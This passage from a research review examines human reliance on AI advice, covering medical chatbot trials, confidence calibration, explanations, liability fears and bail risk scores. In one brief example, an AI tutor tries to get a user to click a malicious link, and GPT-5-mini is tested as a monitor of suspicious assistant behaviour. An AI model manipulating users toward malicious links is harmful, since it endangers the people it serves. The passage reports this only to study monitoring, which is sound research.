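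| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |
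| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians treated "low sensitivity" patients 34 percentage points less often, although the drug helped these patients just as much. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 points, about 17 fewer of every 100 such patients would recover. In the second experiment, physicians believed the labels and also thought a useless drug worked. The labels explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but probably not all of the remaining credit physicians gave the drug, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. Like the chatbot trial, these experiments had no group without an AI, so we don't know how well physicians would have judged the drug without the labels.

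### People who reject right advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. As a result, people often chose the human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better. In the 100-case example, a person who stops using the model after seeing a few of its 20 mistakes goes back to making 30 on their own.

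Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, so they do not dislike algorithms in general. They point out that other researchers have cited Dietvorst and colleagues' work as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Rosbach and colleagues report that participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments gave algorithmic advice a weight of about 0.45, while people typically give advice about 0.3.

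In some more recent trials, a chatbot did better alone than the people using it. In one randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians learn how to use AI or when the chatbot is part of a collaborative workflow.

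When people using a model do worse than the model does alone, they may have rejected its advice, or they may never have received the advice it gave when tested alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these explanations. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and answered what the cause might be and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

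| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full description | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's side of the conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the chatbot |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Just under half of the total drop occurred before participants had any right advice to reject. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants added more later. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

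The rest of the drop came from participants who saw a relevant condition but left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Participants seem to have left out relevant conditions more because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones than because they distrusted the chatbots.

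Using the chatbots made people worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group, who used their usual methods, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether people chose the right place to seek care, which about 43% of participants did. The chatbots alone chose correctly 56% of the time, so following their advice perfectly would still not have been safe. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones contain more knowledge and may generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better test scores will lead to better results for users.

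### Why people misjudge advice

People are less likely to catch a model's errors when they are rare, because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Suppose a wrong decision wastes an hour, and a two-minute check would reveal half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 36 seconds, so a sensible user stops checking. The user then follows all of the wrong advice instead of half, but makes 2 wrong decisions per hundred instead of 10, so overreliance can increase even as decisions improve.

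If a wrong decision did ten times as much harm, checking the AI's advice would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 2%. People do seem to respond to the stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to overrely on an AI when a mistake might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they were judging the tone of a tweet. But checking takes up a busy doctor's time, while an error mostly harms the patient, so the doctor may check too little.

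People can hold on to an early impression of an AI after the evidence no longer supports it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that an early mistake can have the opposite effect, leading people to give up on a model that performs better than they do.

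Fluent text may make wrong advice harder to recognise, since a chatbot can express a mistake as smoothly as a correct answer. One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes research in which accuracy fell most, by about 21%, when the AI gave wrong advice with fluent explanations. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred more to the wrong advice.

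People also often lack feedback on outcomes. Someone who stays at home with a headache and recovers does not learn whether the chatbot identified the cause. Without feedback, people may judge a model by whether it agrees with them. In the 100-case example, the model would then seem 70% accurate instead of 80%, because the person would blame it for all 30 disagreements, including the 20 where it was right and could have corrected the person's mistake.

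Following advice can limit feedback even when outcomes are visible. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians treated all but about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients on average, so they saw little of what happened to such patients without the drug.

To decide when to follow a model's advice, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the model's. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a case, a person with a 70% chance should overrule it and a person with a 50% chance should not. Ma and colleagues argue that people often judge their own chances poorly, so showing them only the model's confidence is not enough. They estimated each person's chance of being right about a case by working out the rules that person seemed to use and testing those rules on similar past cases. In their experiment, 293 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000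 a year. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately when guided by these estimates than when guided by the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

Professional experience does not guarantee that people will rely on AI appropriately either. More experienced pathology experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, gave the AI's advice less weight. Rosbach and colleagues note that this protects experts against wrong advice but may also lead them to neglect right advice.

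### Bias or reasonable deference

Following wrong advice is not always a mistake in reasoning. In the 100-case example, a person who cannot tell when the model is wrong should always follow it. This raises their score from 70 to 80, even though q is then 100%. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes following an AI as a form of delegation, one of several strategies people use to make decisions manageable. To show that reliance is a bias, an experiment must show that people had information that should have changed their minds.

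The physicians who followed meaningless labels did have such information, but its strength depended on what they took the labels to mean. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 12 recovered. If "low sensitivity" meant that 40% would recover with the drug, this result is about 26 times as likely with a false label and a 70% recovery rate as with a true label. A physician who began 90% sure of the label should then be only about 26% sure. If the label meant that 60% would recover, the result is only 1.5 times as likely with a false label, and the physician could reasonably remain 86% sure.

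Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, since the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. The physicians' judgments are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, yet physicians rated it 47 even for the patients it supposedly helped less. They failed to learn from the evidence, though this may have as much to do with how people judge treatments as with how they respond to AI.

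Experiments also tend to contain far more errors than participants have reason to expect. The chatbot in Qazi and colleagues' trial was wrong by design in half of the cases, and the simulated mammography system made no errors at first and was then wrong in 30% of cases. Physicians who expected errors to be rare may have checked the advice enough for ordinary work but too little for the experiment. If a chatbot made such errors in 2% of cases, a 29-point drop in accuracy on those cases would lower overall accuracy by about half a point.

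Even if doctors follow wrong advice because checking seems pointless, and not out of bias, the model's errors still reach patients when a hospital relies on doctors to catch them. If the cause is poor information, telling doctors to be more sceptical will mainly make them reject more right advice. They would gain more from learning which kinds of case the model gets wrong.

Benk and Sokol also object that measures of reliance assume a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The advice was correct about distance, but the decision also depended on safety. The objection is weaker for diagnosis, because a patient either has a brain haemorrhage or does not. But the decision to go to hospital also depends on how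 much risk the person will accept to avoid an unnecessary trip.

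## How the prediction is shown

A system can show the same prediction as a bare answer, a percentage, a page of reasoning or a list of possibilities. Designers choose among these partly to help people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Most of the designs below change how much people rely on a model, but few make people much better at telling good advice from bad.

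### A bare answer or a probability

Showing how confident the model is should help users judge when to trust it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 people, who guessed from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. When the model's confidence was above 80%, these participants adopted its answer more often than the others did. The others followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence.

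The confidence figures did not make people's final answers more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people did worse than the model even where it was unsure. Distrusting an unsure model helps only someone who has a better answer. Where the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures would be more useful to people who know things the model does not. They withheld marital status from the model in some groups, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because one extra fact was too small an advantage.

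*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a similar task with 272 people. Participants who saw information about the model's accuracy made better decisions than those who didn't. Seeing the model's confidence in each prediction helped them judge when to trust it, and seeing how often it had been right about similar people seemed to help slightly more. The researchers chose cases so that these figures were misleadingly high for half of the model's errors, which limited how much they could help.

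The main risk is that the model's stated confidence is wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested language models on a hard multiple-choice exam. They answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Developers can recalibrate stated confidence if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but sometimes it isn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini judge whether AI assistants in recorded conversations were behaving suspiciously. Its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as chance (an AUC of about 0.5), so recalibration could not show which answers were wrong.

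### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

Perfectly calibrated confidence can still mislead a sensible user. Calibration is an average over all cases that receive the same figure, and it can hide large differences between the cases that the user finds suspicious and the cases that the user does not. In this invented example, a doctor forms a view of 600 patients before seeing the model's probability of disease:

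| Doctor's own view | Model's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suspicious | 40% | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Not suspicious | 60% | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Suspicious | 40% | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Suspicious | 60% | 100 | 30 (30%) |

The model is calibrated, since 160 of the 400 patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 with a predicted risk of 60%. The doctor's view is informative too, because 50% of the patients the doctor finds suspicious have the disease, compared with 43% of the others. But when the doctor is suspicious and the model's prediction is 60%, only 30% of patients have the disease, perhaps because the same harmless scar raised both the doctor's suspicion and the model's prediction.

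Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%. The best policy is to treat patients when either the doctor is suspicious or the model predicts 60%, but not both. This leads to 160 mistakes. A sensible doctor is unlikely to discover this policy, because it means treating a suspicious case when the model predicts 40% and sending home an equally suspicious one when it predicts 60%. If a higher prediction never makes the doctor less willing to treat, the best they can do is treat everyone except the 200 patients in the first row, which leads to 200 mistakes.

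Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that infinitely many situations have this problem. It can arise even when the model extracts everything there is to know from its own data, because the person may have other information. Their solution is to require alignment between the model's confidence and the user's own. If h is the user's confidence that the answer is yes before seeing the model's, and b is the model's, then perfect alignment means that

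P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Under perfect alignment, a yes never becomes less likely when either the user or the model becomes more confident of it. Users can then make the best possible decisions while always treating higher confidence as stronger evidence. If alignment is imperfect, the most they can lose by doing so grows in proportion to the size of the violations.

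Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the software would show 20%, 90%, 60% or 30%, depending on the doctor's view, and the doctor could treat everyone above 50%. But the doctor would have to enter that view before seeing the prediction, and the developers would need enough past cases at each level of confidence.

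Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used existing data on 471 people to compare four tasks, including recognising cities in photographs and spotting sarcasm. AI advice improved people's judgements in all four. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone in only one task, recognising cities, which also had the best alignment. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

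A later experiment varied the degree of alignment within a single task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people for a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers set the degree of alignment by controlling which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, players tended to see too few of them, so their own impression misled them.

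When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than those in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups also saw different cards, which may explain part of this gap. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence figures. This raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for even this gain was weak when the first guess had been a bad one. The adjustment had removed less than half of the largest alignment error, so a better one might help more. For now, the experiment is stronger evidence that alignment helps explain why people misuse confidence figures than that multicalibration fixes the problem.

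Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Suppose a user has three levels of confidence and the model has eight. Without alignment, the user has to learn the right response to each of the 24 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need to learn only three thresholds for the model's confidence, one for each level of their own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that this reduces the losses a user must incur while learning, provided that the user finds out the right answer after every decision.

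### An explanation or none

Explanations are meant to let users check a model's reasoning and catch its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) tested this with about 100 people in each condition, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone (complementarity). People who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time.

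This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because it made them more likely to agree with the AI in both cases. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either. The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

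Language models write far more fluent explanations, which seem to have the same mixed effect. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped users recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), explanations, even incorrect ones, often make a model seem more reliable.

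Sometimes an explanation reveals a mistake. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined explanations for 12 right and 12 wrong answers. Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. For example, a model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. A careful reader could reject this answer without knowing any geography. But the other nine explanations for wrong answers were consistent, so readers who looked only for contradictions would have missed most of the errors.

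Checking also takes effort. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that explanations help only if users can verify the answer, and that users verify it only if doing so is easy enough. Longer explanations can therefore be worse. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning complained that it was too long, repetitive and hard to follow.

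A written explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns. This matters less when the explanation is an argument that users can check for themselves, such as a calculation, because a sound argument supports its conclusion wherever it came from. The problem is more serious for a claim that the model ignored a patient's race, which users cannot check from the text.

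### Advice before or after the user's own judgement

People who see advice immediately may never think about the problem themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that prompt people to think first. One design asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. The simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

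| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The prompts reduced the harm from wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the prompts also made people reject some correct advice. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If that estimate is right, the prompts would do more harm than good with an AI that was wrong in much less than a fifth of cases. Participants also found these designs more complex than the designs that showed the advice immediately.

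Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who might seem to need them most. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more successful approach, in which an AI explained its diabetes predictions and guided users in reflecting on them. This reduced overreliance and made users' decisions more accurate.

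Most of this research tests advice that is given only once. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that a chatbot can also elaborate, answer objections and restate its position. Someone who decides to see a doctor about a headache, and then opens the chatbot, may keep to that decision after one reassuring answer but give it up after five. We cannot tell from experiments with a single piece of advice whether thinking first still helps in a long conversation.

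### One answer or several

A single answer may not show how close the alternatives were. One remedy is a conformal prediction set, a list of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. To build it, developers run the model on cases with known answers and find the score that 90% of the right answers reach. For each new case, the software lists every answer that reaches this score. The list is longer when the model's prediction is less certain.

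*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested such lists with 450 people on three tasks. People made more accurate decisions with lists of varying length than with lists of fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. The varying-length lists were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how uncertain the model was, so either feature could explain the gain.

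However, a list does not rank its contents by probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way to use such a list is therefore not fully defined. If a chatbot lists "migraine" and "brain haemorrhage", the chance of a haemorrhage might be 2% or 40%, and someone who would go to hospital for a 10% risk needs to know which. The 90% guarantee is also an average, so it does not apply to every kind of patient.

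Xu and colleagues tested a simpler version with a newer model. They collected 1,886 questions on factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and deceptive AI behaviour, and offered participants help on some of those where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The help consisted of the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions in the final comparison, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini alone 37.7%, and people who saw the two answers 38.3%.

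| Type of help | Accuracy when the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Help with subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, and participants adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. But they did no worse on these questions than people without help, so the experiment shows that two answers did little to help people correct the model, not that the suggestions harmed their accuracy. Participants also tended to focus on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

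### A whole answer or help with parts

Splitting a question into parts might let people contribute what they know without first seeing a complete answer that could sway them. In the other version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People were asked to help with the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one.

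This method avoided the uneven effect of the two suggestions, but mainly because it brought no significant benefit whether the model was right or wrong. Compared with no help, accuracy was 7.7 points lower when the model was right and 1.2 points higher when it was wrong, and both differences could be due to chance. Over all 122 questions, accuracy was about 26%, slightly below that of people without help.

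Subtasks worked better when a question consisted of separate steps. On factual questions that required several searches, accuracy with subtasks was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, because people had to consider many constraints together. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few questions, but some of the failures have a clear cause. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could not correct the mistake by answering them well.

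### When the wording changes the decision

The words around a prediction can affect a decision even if the facts stay the same. A drug that works for 70% of patients fails for 30%, but a doctor may be less willing to prescribe it after reading only about the failures. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases in which a model's way of presenting information leads people to worse decisions. They measure the loss as

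value lost = payoff from using the information rationally − payoff the person actually gets

Researchers asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing exam, then read a language model's analysis and reconsider their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and all eight models tested helped more often than they harmed. But on average, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of responses. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment, but switched after reading the model's warning that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

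People who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was right, so following wrong advice does not explain all of these changes. The experiment cannot show that the wording was responsible, because nobody read the same facts in neutral language, and an analysis with the right answer may still contain a misleading claim. The formula cannot show this either, because it counts every misuse of information as a loss, including correlation neglect.

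To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers had the models present the same facts. They tested the texts on two simulated readers, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. With text from GPT-5.1, the Bayesian reader was right 92.3% of the time and the biased one 91.9%. With text from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 80.1% and 74.0%. The wider gap between readers with Llama's text suggests that wording matters more with weaker models, but the readers were language models, not people. The Bayesian reader's lower score with Llama's text also suggests that this text left out or garbled some facts.

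*U-Lens* (2026) cites research in which hedges and statements of confidence changed how much people trusted and relied on a model, and how well they performed. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes language models' tendency to make firm statements where the evidence calls for "might" or "I don't know". A person with a headache who reads "this is a migraine" may assume that there is almost no danger and stay at home, even if the model would have put the risk of something serious at 15% when asked for a number.

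## Incentives, liability and workload

A doctor can understand a prediction and still make a bad choice for the patient, because the doctor also has to think about lawsuits, managers and the other patients waiting. Some of these pressures exist without a model, but a recommendation can add to them, because rejecting it leaves a record that the doctor went against advice.

### When a mistake against advice costs more

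McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who shares the aims of the tool's designer, except that this person faces a larger penalty for a mistake if it went against the recommendation. The extra penalty may come from an audit or public criticism. It may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both against the recommended action.

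Let c₁ be the harm of treating a healthy patient and c₂ the harm of missing a disease, so that the best threshold for treatment is a probability of c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂). Now suppose that the model recommends treatment, and that missing the disease would therefore cost the doctor an extra Δ. The doctor treats when the probability is above

c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If the model instead recommends no treatment, and the doctor would pay an extra Δ for treating a healthy patient against this advice, the threshold becomes (c₁ + Δ) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With the harms from earlier examples, 1 for unneeded treatment and 3 for a missed disease, the thresholds are:

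| Model's recommendation | Doctor's cost for a mistake against it | Doctor treats above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| Treat | 3 (no extra cost) | 25% |
| Treat | 6 | 14.3% |
| Treat | 9 | 10% |
| Don't treat | 3 instead of 1 | 50% |

The doctor's beliefs are the same in every row. In the following invented example, the doctor's examination adds information that the model lacks:

| Doctor's examination | Model's recommendation | Patients | Have the disease | Harm if treated | Harm if untreated |
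|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | Treat | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Worrying | Don't treat | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Reassuring | Treat | 300 | 60 | 240 | 180 |
| Reassuring | Don't treat | 500 | 25 | 475 | 75 |

Without the model, the doctor treats the 200 patients with worrying examinations, and the total harm is 385. With the model and no fear of blame, the doctor treats only the patients in the first row, and the harm falls to 365. But if a missed disease is twice as bad for the doctor when the model recommended treatment, the doctor also treats the 300 patients in the third row, because their 20% risk is above the new threshold of 14.3%. The harm then rises to 425, which is more than without the model. The model would cause the same harm by deciding alone, because the doctor now follows every recommendation, whatever the examination shows.

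McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the extra penalty for wrongly departing from a recommendation makes people follow recommendations at least as often and never improves their decisions. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. As the penalty grows without limit, people depart from the advice only when they are sure it is wrong.

One remedy is to give the recommendation that doctors fear going against less often. Another is to give no recommendation when the model is unsure. In the example, the software could show "no recommendation" for the 400 patients it now recommends treating. A doctor who knew how the software worked would learn just as much about these patients, but could return to the 25% threshold. The harm would then fall back to 365. This works only if nobody later treats "no recommendation" as a warning that the doctor ignored.

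### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have reason to fear overruling AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died. Participants read one of five versions, one with no mention of AI and four in which an AI either found or missed the problem the radiologist missed. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

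| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors in a chest case sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it.

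We can use these figures to estimate how far fear of losing a lawsuit might move the doctor's threshold. Suppose the weight of 3 that the doctor gives to a missed disease rises in proportion to the chance of losing in court. An AI warning then raises it to about 3.9, and the threshold for treatment falls from 25% to about 20%. This shift is smaller than the one in the example above, but the calculation leaves out the possibility that patients sue more often when they learn that an AI had found the problem. Doctors may also fear a lawsuit more than the odds justify.

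In a 2026 study with 282 mock jurors, the same research group tested whether reading a scan twice could protect a radiologist from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already there, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after the warning. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. Reading every scan twice also takes time that a hospital may not have.

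These results come from hypothetical cases. Most real malpractice claims are settled out of court, and Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents involve AI. The experiments are better evidence of what doctors might reasonably fear than of how often they would lose a lawsuit.

A fearful doctor can order another scan or test whenever the AI raises an alarm. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that these extra tests cost patients money and cause them anxiety and discomfort. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who overruled right advice would give doctors another reason to follow the AI.

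### Blame and bail in Kentucky

A recommendation can also reduce the consequences of a mistake for the person who follows it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this with about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The law did not change how the algorithm calculated risk, and it gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

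After judges began receiving the recommendation, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. Decisions about high-risk defendants did not change in the same way. The recommendation was based on ratings that judges already had, so it should have changed little if recommendations only conveyed information.

The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the high-risk threshold. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges learned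 almost nothing new about them from the rating.

Albright's explanation is that the legislature now shared the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the public can see only a judge's lenient mistakes. Suppose that detaining someone needlessly harms society and the judge by 1 unit each, while a released defendant's misconduct harms society by 3 units and the judge, through criticism, by 9. The judge would then release only people whose risk is below 10%, although the right threshold for society is 25%. A recommendation to release that removes two thirds of the criticism would raise the judge's threshold to 25%.

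So the same mechanism can distort a doctor's decisions and correct a judge's. The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may have done what they thought the legislature wanted.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone, and often did. Albright's figures imply that they still required money bail from roughly half of the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so these overrides were harsher than the recommendation. In a review of reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in either state. Bail decisions could still have become more lenient, because some defendants who receive money bail can pay it and go home. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kentucky's tool also increased racial disparities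 in pretrial release.

Public scrutiny can also push judges to follow harsh recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detention brought little visible benefit.

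### Different aims in Virginia

Judges may depart from a risk score because they care about something it does not measure. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, aiming to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines also allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. Judges kept the final say in both cases.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores influenced judges' sentencing decisions. It compared nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration with those who scored just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all those recommended for an alternative received one.

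Judges also departed from the scores in the lenient direction, especially for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to have high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The figures below compare defendants under 23 with older ones:

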